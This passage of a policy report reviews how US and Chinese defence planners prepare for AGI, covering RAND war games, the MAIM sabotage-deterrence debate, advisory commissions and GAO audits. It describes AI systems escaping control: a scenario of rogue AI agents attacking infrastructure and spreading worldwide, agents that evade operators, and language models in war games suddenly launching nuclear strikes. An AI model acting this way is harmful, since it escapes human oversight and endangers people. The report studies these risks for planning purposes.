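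Mitre stressed in a later talk, summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), that solving one problem can make another worse. For example, if the United States hurries to build a wonder weapon before China does, it gives China a reason to hurry too, or to strike first. Planners who deal with each problem separately would miss this.

### The Infinite Potential exercises

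RAND's main series of games, Infinite Potential, turns several of these problems into crises. Ten to 16 players usually meet for two hours, without preparation. In many sessions they act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. They discuss what to recommend, then discuss it again after the crisis changes.

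Girven, of RAND, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year or so. The runs took more than 1,400 hours of participants' combined time. RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total at hundreds of simulations. RAND publishes its reports on individual scenarios under the same main title.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In it, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computers worldwide and taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

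What players recommended in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Favoured response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, across borders | Necessary partner |

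A president can't mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China for close help, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the right response in the second. This is the most useful finding in the series, and it doesn't depend much on who was playing, because the two responses would be incompatible for any government.

Players also looked for "no-regret" steps that would help no matter who was responsible. They suggested hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

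The players soon found that they didn't know how to do much of this. In every run they doubted whether the government could shut down so many machines at once. Private companies make and run the machines, some of them abroad, and the players had no ready way to coordinate with those companies. They also didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They wanted specialists who could quickly take apart an AI model, but many noted that most such people work for AI companies.

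In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area and would also damage systems the players were trying to save. The groups had no rules of engagement for such an opponent. All four also wanted a back channel to China, which would have to exist before the crisis. The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should help by smashing suspect machines.

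*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a game centered on the instability problem. Players first hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. Some players thought falling behind China was the greater danger and recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Others worried more about threats to humanity and would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

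The players' definitions of AGI affected how long they thought they had to act. Those who believed that the first to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive measures that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The steering committee could have the same problem, since Congress didn't define AGI in its instructions. Players also had to judge whether the Chinese schedule and the company's claim were technically credible. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI could help assess the company's claim if the company gave them the model, but they couldn't test a Chinese programme that had barely begun.

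A third scenario, Viral Uplift, concerns non-experts and states that gain biological weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped design, causing a pandemic while several states and groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural epidemic.

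In all three scenarios, every player represents the American side. Intelligence Rising, an older game, has separate teams play technology companies and governments such as China's and America's. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that the companies usually race each other, and often neglect safety internally while stressing it to governments. Governments that think they are losing sometimes take military action to stop whoever is ahead. The players create the rivalry in this game, whereas in Infinite Potential the facilitator introduces it in a briefing.

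### The courses of action

The options that players and their designers consider fall into six broad groups, and most of them get in each other's way.

The first option is to race ahead. Players in Two Moonshots suggested investing public money, loosening energy regulation and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Racing makes sense if the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage. If others can copy the result within months, racing gains a country little and leaves less time for testing.

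Protecting model weights would make AI models harder to copy. A thief who takes the finished weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it, so any country in an AI race has a strong reason to guard them. But tight security slows a company's own researchers, who have to work with fewer tools and colleagues.

Export controls instead limit the rival's supplies, mainly of advanced chips. CNAS (2026) recommends keeping American resources and technology from aiding China's AI development. These controls act slowly because the chips China already has will keep working, and they give China more reason to make its own.

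Counter-AI defence assumes that some rival will get a dangerous model anyway. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a broader form of this defence, in which the United States makes its whole AI industry resilient. If data centres can survive an attack or recover quickly, an enemy has less to gain by attacking them. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower protected enough of its nuclear forces that the other could not win by striking first.

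The fifth option is to make agreements with rivals. A paper by RAND researchers, which RAND summarised in August 2025, argued that at least some cooperation would probably leave both the United States and China better off, but that it would take deliberate diplomacy because it wouldn't develop by itself. CNAS also wants diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda. An agreement to slow down depends on each side's ability to check on the other, and the sixth option, threatened sabotage, is partly an attempt to provide that ability.

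### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, gave the proposal its name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, the company that later built the DualChem test. They use "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, not the federal one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It runs as follows:

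1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. Rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully.
3. The lead could open up quickly. If AI systems did all the research on their successors, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", a small advantage might soon become overwhelming.
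4. The state might also lose control of the system, and that would endanger everyone, including its allies. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether it goes well or badly.
5. They also have the means. Large data centres are difficult to put underground, most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.
6. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for superintelligence in the first place.

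Hendrycks and Khoja think that countries would threaten sabotage with or without a doctrine, so they recommend making the threats orderly. States would discuss which activities they would not tolerate and agree on an escalation ladder, which might run from a warning to a cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. They would also avoid hardening their own projects so heavily that it looked like preparation for a breakout. This advice conflicts with that of Frelinger and Mueller, who want American AI to be hard to sabotage. It also limits how well a country can protect its model weights, since security that keeps out Chinese spies makes it harder for China to see what the project is doing.

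Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, given that China is probably only months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI automates AI research, could turn those months into a much larger gap. They add that most leading AI companies plan to automate their research, and that a government can't base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. This is a fair argument for preparing, but it doesn't show that a recursion would work.

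Detection is a harder problem. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving a rival no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could draw the line earlier if necessary. But a rival also has to know when someone has crossed the line. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether people or AI systems are directing the research inside, and a company might go from 95 per cent automation to 100 per cent without changing the building. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on spies at first and on inspections later. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an institute that favours an international halt, points out that such schemes assume outsiders can monitor for some level of progress and interrupt it before smarter-than-human systems appear.

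Wildeford and Delaney argue that attribution is harder under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence, where the victim of a missile attack would usually know whom to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't involve retaliation, because sabotage stops the project directly, and that a government can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Their reply is right about a single crippling attack but less convincing about the escalation ladder, whose lower steps are meant as warnings. A government that can't tell who sent a warning doesn't know whose demands to meet. Training runs also fail by accident, and a government might mistake such a failure for an attack. The Robot Insurgency players were ready to treat a cyberattack as an act of war if they thought China had launched it.

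Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early and start a wider conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that clear lines and regular talks would reduce it. The military action in Intelligence Rising supports the premise that states won't accept a rival pulling ahead, but it is also the kind of resort to force that Rehman and colleagues fear. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme is not very reassuring either, because Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack and China has hundreds.

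Rehman and colleagues also ask whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that suffers sabotage loses the same thing, so it may as well try. Suppose that success is worth V, that sabotage happens with probability s and that it costs the state an extra C on top of the lost project. Leaving aside what the project costs to run, the expected value of racing is

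(1 − s)V − sC

If C is zero, this is positive unless sabotage is certain, so even a 90 per cent chance of sabotage would not deter a state from racing. For a 90 per cent chance to deter, C has to be more than a ninth of V, which is a lot if V is military dominance of the world. Hendrycks and Khoja mention some things that would add to C. A racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, which slows its research, and its defiance would justify stronger measures against it. Those measures could make C large enough, but they are also the most likely to lead to war.

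Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM could still be useful if it only slowed a race and revealed who was determined to run it. They also call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation", because states that can already watch and disrupt each other have a reason to accept inspections. The RAND researchers who studied cooperation did not expect it to happen organically. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. CNAS has proposed a more practical test, an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise would be more informative if a separate team played China and could respond.

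### How far to trust the games

The Robot Insurgency findings come from four sessions with 50 players in all. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third session, one official played alongside 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues report several points that came up in every session, but four sessions are too few to show that nearly all groups would raise them. If only half of all possible groups would raise a given point, it would still come up in all four sessions one time in 16. RAND also chose many of the players for their interest in AI, so a typical cabinet might raise different points.

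Designers also influence the results. Smith and colleagues found that attribution was a central need, but they had withheld the attacker's identity and listed attribution among the questions for the first turn. They also chose to emphasise loss of control and adjusted the scenario slightly between sessions. RAND analysts then judged from written notes which issues had mattered most. Donors to the work include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI, though RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

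Military games with far larger budgets have the same problem. In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 Pentagon exercise, a retired general playing the enemy sank much of the simulated American fleet with a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next.

RAND plans to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. If RAND ran enough sessions of both versions, it could measure how much that ability changes what players recommend. This would be better evidence for funding attribution than players saying they want it.

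Even then, the result would show how people behave in a two-hour meeting when they know that nobody will die. No one has shown that players' choices in AGI games match what governments do in real crises, and there has been no AGI crisis to compare them with. Robot Insurgency was set in late 2025 or early 2026, and that period passed without an attack like the one in the scenario. This doesn't count against the exercise, because its designers never predicted an attack, and a real one would not have shown that the players' answers were right.

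## What committees and scanning bodies produce, and what becomes of it

A committee has to put its advice in writing, and the type of document it writes largely determines whether anyone has to respond.

If a panel concludes that every AI agent on a military network needs an off switch, it can publish a report with a classified annex that lists the networks without one. Members of Congress can ask questions about the public part, and cleared officials can use the annex to see where to start. A threat assessment would describe who might hijack the agents, which helps intelligence agencies decide what to watch, but others usually decide how to respond. A principle, such as "people must be able to deactivate AI systems", gives engineers and lawyers a common standard, though nobody has to meet it until someone turns it into a rule. A strategy sets goals and may name the office that will pursue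 them.

A directive is an order from the department's leaders, so officials can't simply ignore it, but a later secretary can cancel it. Laws last longer, so advisers who want a lasting change often draft the legislation themselves. Congress can also create an office to install the switches, but that office still needs funding. The NDAA authorises spending, while a separate appropriations act supplies the money, so a programme can exist in law without any money to spend.

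The NDAA is still the best route for turning advice on AI into law. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through it. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI policy, counts 37 AI-related sections in the 2026 act.

### JASON's advice on AGI

JASON is a group of independent scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, often in secret. The Pentagon's research office commissioned JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to explain deep learning and how it might relate to AGI. Deep learning trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data.

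The scientists described AGI as a small research area, better known among futurists and science-fiction writers than its results deserved, and saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". They thought most computer scientists considered the claim that AGI threatened humanity "at best uninformed". They advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest because the field was "not currently a rapidly advancing area of AI".

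The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) still described a general view among experts that human-level AI was many decades away. A Harvard study quoted in the Washington Times (2017) expressed more concern, warning that hypotheses about a threat to humanity's existence were "speculative but plausible".

JASON's judgement looks poor in 2026. The best general-purpose models now write software, break into simulated networks, draft memos and answer chemistry questions, and few people would say that general ability is advancing slowly. Researchers still disagree about whether any of these models is AGI, and JASON used a demanding definition, a machine that could do any task a person might do.

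JASON went wrong by treating AGI as a separate field and judging it by that field's researchers, budget and results. It expected deep learning to affect AGI "only modestly", but general ability then came from deep learning. Five months after the study, Google researchers published the transformer. Models built on it learn mainly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, so they depend much less on the hand-labelled data that JASON said deep learning then required. JASON received unclassified briefings, largely from academics, who may not have known what the companies were about to try.

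Other parts of the study have aged well. JASON noticed that leading research increasingly required the data and computing power of large organisations. It also warned that engineers had no good way to show that deep learning was reliable, a problem the Federation of American Scientists identified at the time as a potential obstacle to military use.

It is hard to tell what the Pentagon did with this advice. JASON addressed its six recommendations to "DoD senior leadership" and named no office, date or sum of money. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that officials read and carefully considered all such reports. Steven Aftergood, who followed JASON's work for the Federation, told Motherboard that the reports were "purely advisory" but often influential. In September 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced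 research agency, announced an AI campaign of more than $2 billion, partly to make AI more reliable. That fits JASON's advice, but DARPA had many other reasons for the campaign and counted some existing programmes in the total.

The effect of the advice on AGI is even harder to trace, because an agency that follows a recommendation to spend little leaves the same record as one that never read it. JASON also didn't say what developments should prompt a review. A condition such as "review this if one model can do several unrelated jobs without retraining" would have given the Pentagon a reason to reopen the question by about 2020. In 2019 the Pentagon dropped the contract that paid for JASON's studies, and the nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, took it over.

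### The Defense Innovation Board's principles

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon then chaired by Eric Schmidt, proposed that the Pentagon's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means staff can find out how a system was built and why it produced a result. "Governable" means people can detect unintended behaviour and turn the system off.

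Mark Esper, then the defence secretary, adopted all five principles in February 2020, less than four months later. Few advisory boards get an answer that quickly. It helped that the principles were short, cost nothing to announce and required no armed service to give anything up.

Esper's staff weakened the last principle. The board wanted either a person or an automatic mechanism to be able to shut a system down, and mentioned escalation as a particular concern. The adopted version left out both details. An automatic cut-off would be useful against an AI agent that can do a lot of damage before an officer notices.

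The board made no dated forecast, but it based the fifth principle on an expectation that AI systems would sometimes do things nobody intended. That expectation has proved accurate enough that American agencies need guidance on AI agents that evade their operators.

Esper put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, later part of the CDAO, in charge of coordinating the work. In 2022 the Pentagon published an implementation plan that divided the tasks among named offices. In 2023 it revised its directive on autonomous weapons to require that any AI in them follow the principles, so a weapons developer now has to address the principles to get approval. But most posts in the responsible-AI office were still empty in early 2026.

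NATO's defence ministers adopted an AI strategy in October 2021. Its six principles closely resemble the five American ones, with lawfulness as the main addition. A year later the ministers created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to oversee the strategy. In 2023 the board began work on a certification standard that would let developers check their systems against the principles.

NATO's 2021 strategy soon fell behind the technology. NATO revised it in July 2024, partly because of generative AI, which the public summary of the 2021 version had not discussed. The new version still listed an alliance-wide system for testing AI as something to build. NATO's members pay for most of their own equipment, so a NATO strategy has little direct effect on spending. NATO did buy a version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025, about six months after its military headquarters set out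 what it needed. The purchase fit the strategy's aim of faster adoption, but NATO would probably have made it without the strategy because the headquarters wanted a command system.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act of 2018. Its broad remit included the risks of military AI, its implications for international law and the sharing of training data, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018). Schmidt chaired this body too. Its 15 members came from government, universities and companies such as Amazon, Google and Oracle.

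The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) campaigned to get its proposals adopted, and it delivered them in batches instead of waiting for its final report. *NSCAI First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) had one appendix with a funding table and another with draft legislation that congressional aides could paste into a bill. A later batch contained 35 recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. The staff stayed on after the final report in March 2021. Yll Bajraktari, the executive director, told Defense Daily that they had about six months to win support for the proposals and get the easier ones carried out.

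Congress put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the 2021 NDAA, a former spokesperson said in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). They ranged from testing recruits' computational thinking to paying for civilian research. The Batch also repeats a claim from Wired that more than 190 laws in 2021 contained the commission's recommendations. That number is too high for federal laws, because the defence act the president signed on 27 December 2021 was only the 81st public law of a Congress that began that January. It may be a count of individual provisions. Neither figure gives the share of the commission's proposals that became law.

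Some of the changes were also weaker than the proposals. The commission wanted a steering committee on emerging technology, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs among its chairs. Congress allowed the defence secretary to create one but didn't require it. The commission also wanted the Pentagon's AI centre to report to the secretary, but the 2021 act put it under the deputy secretary. That arrangement lasted until the Pentagon's reorganisation of August 2025.

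Congress also required the defence secretary, under section 247 of the next defence act, to report each year for two years on every commission recommendation that concerned his department. As ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* sets out, he had to say whether and when he would carry out each one, and with what extra resources or powers. He had to justify any rejection. A recommendation is harder to ignore when the department must tell the committees that authorise its budget that it plans to do nothing. The law didn't require the Pentagon to publish these answers.

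The government acted less reliably on the commission's funding goals. The early goals, kept in StratML's archive of strategic plans, included doubling spending on non-defence AI research in a single year and piloting a national research resource to give academics access to computing power and data. The National Science Foundation started the pilot in January 2024. In its final report, the commission raised its target for non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. A group of senators including Mike Rounds repeated that figure in 2024, when the government was spending only a few billion dollars a year.

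The commission also urged more support for American chip factories, and in 2022 Congress provided about $52 billion for the chip industry, by far the largest sum matching any of the commission's proposals. But chip companies had lobbied for the same support, and a worldwide chip shortage had stopped car production lines, so Congress might well have acted without the commission.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's central warning was that the United States could lose its military-technical superiority. Its *Foundations of Future Defense* attributed this forecast to senior military leaders, who expected the loss "in the coming years" if current trends did not change. The forecast is almost impossible to score because it has no date, and if the United States keeps its lead, the commission's supporters can say that the country heeded the warning.

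The commission's target of an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025 is easier to check. It meant that troops would have basic digital skills and the software and infrastructure to use AI throughout their work. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Emil Michael's later statement that only 80,000 personnel, about 2 per cent of a workforce of roughly 3.5 million, were using commercial AI tools in December 2025. By June 2026 the number was 1.5 million, or 43 per cent. The Pentagon missed the date but made up much of the shortfall in access within six months, because a commercial product had become good enough to give to everyone. Access doesn't show that people use the tools well, and the commission had been at least as concerned about skills.

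### What happened to the Pentagon's plans

GAO, Congress's auditor, provides the best evidence of follow-through because it checks for years whether its recommendations are carried out. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), GAO's review of nine Pentagon strategies and plans for AI, found that none fully described the resources and investments needed or the risks of adopting AI. The Pentagon accepted all seven recommendations, and by August 2026 GAO had closed six as implemented.

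GAO counts six of the seven recommendations as implemented, but several of the six mostly required a document. One asked for a roadmap for moving users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The Pentagon produced a roadmap, and GAO counts the recommendation as implemented, although the Pentagon later replaced the platform with other tools. Another asked for common terminology. GAO closed it based on a 2023 memo, but its separate review of the workforce found that the Pentagon's plans still used inconsistent terms. The change to "super intelligence" is unlikely to have made them more consistent.

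GAO's remaining open recommendation is that the Pentagon define who does what when several of its parts work together on AI. In September 2024 officials expected to publish the AI office's charter within a month and a fuller directive after that. The charter came out in November 2024, but the Pentagon then reorganised the office, so the charter needed updating before the directive was finished. Officials now expect to complete both by April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation. Unlike a strategy, which lets every service keep its own programmes, a document on roles has to put some services under another office's lead.

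Plans for AI staffing have gone worse. The Pentagon named AI expertise as a priority in 2018, and the national commission called the talent shortage one of the greatest obstacles to its 2025 target. At the end of 2023 the Pentagon still couldn't identify who was in its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Pentagon had described the relevant jobs but hadn't made anyone responsible for marking them in its personnel systems or set a timetable.

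The Pentagon responded with a plan to mark the jobs by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by March 2027, and said it would need extra money. As of September 2025, it had sent GAO nothing further and had not fully implemented any of the three recommendations. Planners need the job markings to know how many people could investigate a misbehaving AI agent.

RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* recommended early on that the Pentagon match the authority of its AI leaders to the resources they needed, and that it set baselines and measures of progress. Without a baseline, officials can't tell whether a strategy has changed anything.

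The Pentagon also isn't learning systematically from its AI purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies. Officials at all four said they weren't ready to share lessons because no policy required them to collect any. One team may discover that a contract needs a clause on testing after every model update, and the next team may still leave it out.

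### Reports that nobody has time to write

The Pentagon's work on AI competes with many other demands from Congress. New reporting requirements rose from 513 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,429 in 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Management* (2022). These figures count the new requirements in each year, including some for briefings, though news stories often present them as the number of reports.

The Pentagon office that handles relations with Congress can take three to six months to find the reporting requirements in legislation and assign them, sometimes to the wrong office. GAO also found that officials kept separate tracking systems and mostly delivered reports on paper. The Pentagon began to reform the process, but a GAO director told Federal News Network that 10 of the 11 components GAO interviewed didn't know about the reform. Both of GAO's recommendations were still open in early 2026.

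Pentagon officials say AI helps them produce the reports faster. Michael said in June 2026 that he could load the relevant papers into an AI tool and get a draft in five hours instead of 200. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for a report and called the result its best in five years. He didn't identify the report, so the claim can't be checked, and the people praising the report had produced it themselves. According to Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, it is unclear how the Pentagon checks such reports for accuracy. The article also reports that the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI after researchers found numerous AI-generated errors in its case studies.

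If all 1,429 requirements took 200 hours each, they would occupy about 140 people full time for a year. At five hours each, they would occupy four. These figures are illustrative, because Michael was giving an example and a briefing takes less time than a long report. But for a routine account of last year's spending, a quick draft that someone then checks is clearly an improvement.

Much of the value of preparing advice on advanced AI may lie in the hours of staff work that an AI tool would save. A staff officer who spends three weeks on a report has to ask the Navy and the Air Force for their positions, discovers that they disagree, and takes the dispute to someone who can settle it. An AI tool that summarises existing papers will produce a smooth paragraph covering both positions, without anyone having to settle the dispute. Michael sits on the steering committee, so he will have some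 say in whether it prepares its own report through staff work or with an AI tool.

### What the products that led to action had in common

The advisers differed most clearly in whether officials could adopt their text unchanged. Esper could sign five principles, and Congress could copy the commission's draft legislation. JASON told the Pentagon's leaders to support a discipline of AI engineering, but someone would first have had to turn that advice into a programme.

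Progress also depended on whether someone was responsible for the next step. Esper named an office to coordinate the principles, and Congress required the secretary to answer the commission point by point. No one was responsible for the workforce plan, and it made little progress. The commission's staff also stayed on after publication to promote their proposals, while the JASON scientists' job ended when they delivered their study.

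Accuracy seems to have mattered less. JASON was right about reliability in 2017, but the Pentagon was still struggling with it years later. The commission's influence on Congress didn't depend on whether its forecast about military superiority was correct.

How easy a proposal was to adopt may explain its success as much as any of this. Officials readily adopted principles and strategies, which required little of them, but were slow to settle who was in charge or pay for staff. Advisers who want quick results may also choose proposals that officials already favour, so good drafting could get credit for decisions that officials would have made anyway.

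The evidence for all these patterns is thin. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of draft legislation from that of a famous chairman, particularly when Schmidt led two of the bodies. All four cases are well known, and a study that everyone ignored is less likely to become so. The count of 19 recommendations comes from the commission's own former spokesperson. Classified annexes may have led to decisions that outsiders can't see.

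The Pentagon's answers under section 247 would be better evidence, because they were supposed to cover every recommendation about the department, including those it rejected. If Congress released the unclassified parts, a researcher could check whether proposals that came with a draft law, a named office or a price were accepted more often than the rest.

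## How China's military and European defence ministries do the same work

Auditors and reporters can trace American planning for advanced AI over many years, but China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), reveal much less about theirs. No public document shows whether the PLA has a committee on AGI, what it forecasts or whether its leaders acted on those forecasts. Outsiders rely on Chinese military newspapers and journals, thousands of purchase notices and some speeches. Britain and France describe their organisations openly but publish much less about what those organisations conclude.

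### Who thinks about AI for the PLA

The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. A Science and Technology Commission under it sponsors long-range defence research and convenes expert groups. Chinese media reported in 2016 that one group would deal with intelligent unmanned systems. The groups' advice is not public.

The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading institution for doctrine, also reports to the Central Military Commission. In 2017 it took over six technical institutes, so the people who write about future wars now work in the same organisation as AI engineers. The National Defense University trains senior commanders and has led the PLA's use of AI in war games, while the National University of Defense Technology trains engineers and does research. In 2023 the Party added a civilian body, the Central Science and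 Technology Commission. IGCC, a University of California research institute, describes its creation as part of a wider effort to join the most strategic parts of China's civilian and military systems (IGCC 2025).

All these bodies work within one doctrine, "intelligentised" warfare. In 2020, Xi described the PLA's modernisation as mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation. A navy, for example, first buys modern patrol aircraft, then connects them to a network that collects their sonar data, and finally uses AI to pick a submarine out of the data and suggest which ship should attack it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of more than 100 articles, found that most of the research aims to speed up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA theorists borrow some of this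 from abroad, but *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) notes that they study American and Russian concepts closely without simply copying them.

In March 2026 a Chinese military spokesman named intelligentisation as a defence spending priority for the first time. *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读* (Guo, 2026), an article for the *Global Times* group, quotes a Chinese military expert as saying that the intelligentisation stage has only just begun.

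The PLA also wants AI to do some of its horizon scanning. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In some of them, the PLA sought software that would use news, social media and business data to forecast political unrest, world events and new technology. Like NATO's paper-counting tool, such a system could draw only on what others chose to publish. Nobody outside the PLA can say whether any of these systems works.

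### AGI in the PLA's newspaper

On 21 January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, published a full page on AGI. Hu Xiaofeng, one of its two writers, held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. Both writers work at the National Defense University's joint operations college, which trains China's senior commanders.

Rong and Hu (2025) argue in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* that AGI would do more than slightly improve existing weapons. They expect it to speed up science, and they think autonomous weapons with AGI would be strong in attack and hard to defend against.

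Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI could end war. Many wars start because one side misjudges the other's strength, and better predictions should make such mistakes less common. They answer that better predictions could also make leaders overconfident. If attacking is easier than defending, the best defence is to strike first, so AGI could make war more likely even while it reduced mistakes. Jim Mitre of RAND gave the US Senate a similar warning about instability two months later.

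Their second puzzle is about deterrence. A weapon that can fire by itself is faster and deters an enemy better than one that has to wait for an officer's permission, but it leaves life-and-death decisions to a machine. Rong and Hu cite war-gaming research in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They also cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They insist that AI must stay under human control, but they don't say how, and they leave open whether people could control a powerful AGI at all.

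The article therefore combines the adversary and safety framings. Its closing advice is to learn to cooperate with AGI and to guard against an enemy's AGI "surprise strike". Its publication shows that the PLA's newspaper was willing to print these ideas, but not that commanders plan around them. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters, such as how to buy and use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

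It is harder to tell whether China is pursuing AGI because the usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A plan to develop it might aim to match the human mind or to put chatbots in factories. Rong and Hu avoided the problem by using the English letters "AGI" after their first mention of the term, which government documents seldom do. The translator criticises a Jamestown Foundation analyst who claimed in October 2025 that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy, because much of his evidence fits the general-purpose meaning better.

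Most Western specialists think the Chinese government cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI. Its August 2025 plan aims for 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Chinese companies are more ambitious, and DeepSeek's founder has said, "Our destination is AGI." An American committee asking whether "China" is racing to AGI could get different answers about the government and the companies, and it has little public evidence about the army.

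### Falling behind and losing control

Chinese military writers worry a good deal about falling behind. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a Georgetown University study of 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022, found that many defence experts thought the PLA still trailed the US military. The concern persisted in May 2026, when the political commissar of the National University of Defense Technology called on China to "fundamentally reverse dependence on others" in core technologies, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Military official emphasizes innovation, self-reliance*. China's dependence extends to computing power. In January 2026 the head of Alibaba's Qwen models said American laboratories had between ten and a hundred times as much of it as Chinese ones.

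The Pentagon told Congress that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Both sides may be right, since a company can get close to the leaders with far fewer chips if it uses them well. Each military also has a reason to stress the other's strength when it asks for money.

The PLA doubts its own officers too. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues say that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for these weaknesses. But officers who can't judge a situation without help are less likely to notice when the AI misjudges it. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, adds that leaders troubled by corruption might want AI-enabled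 command so that they can bypass disloyal officers.

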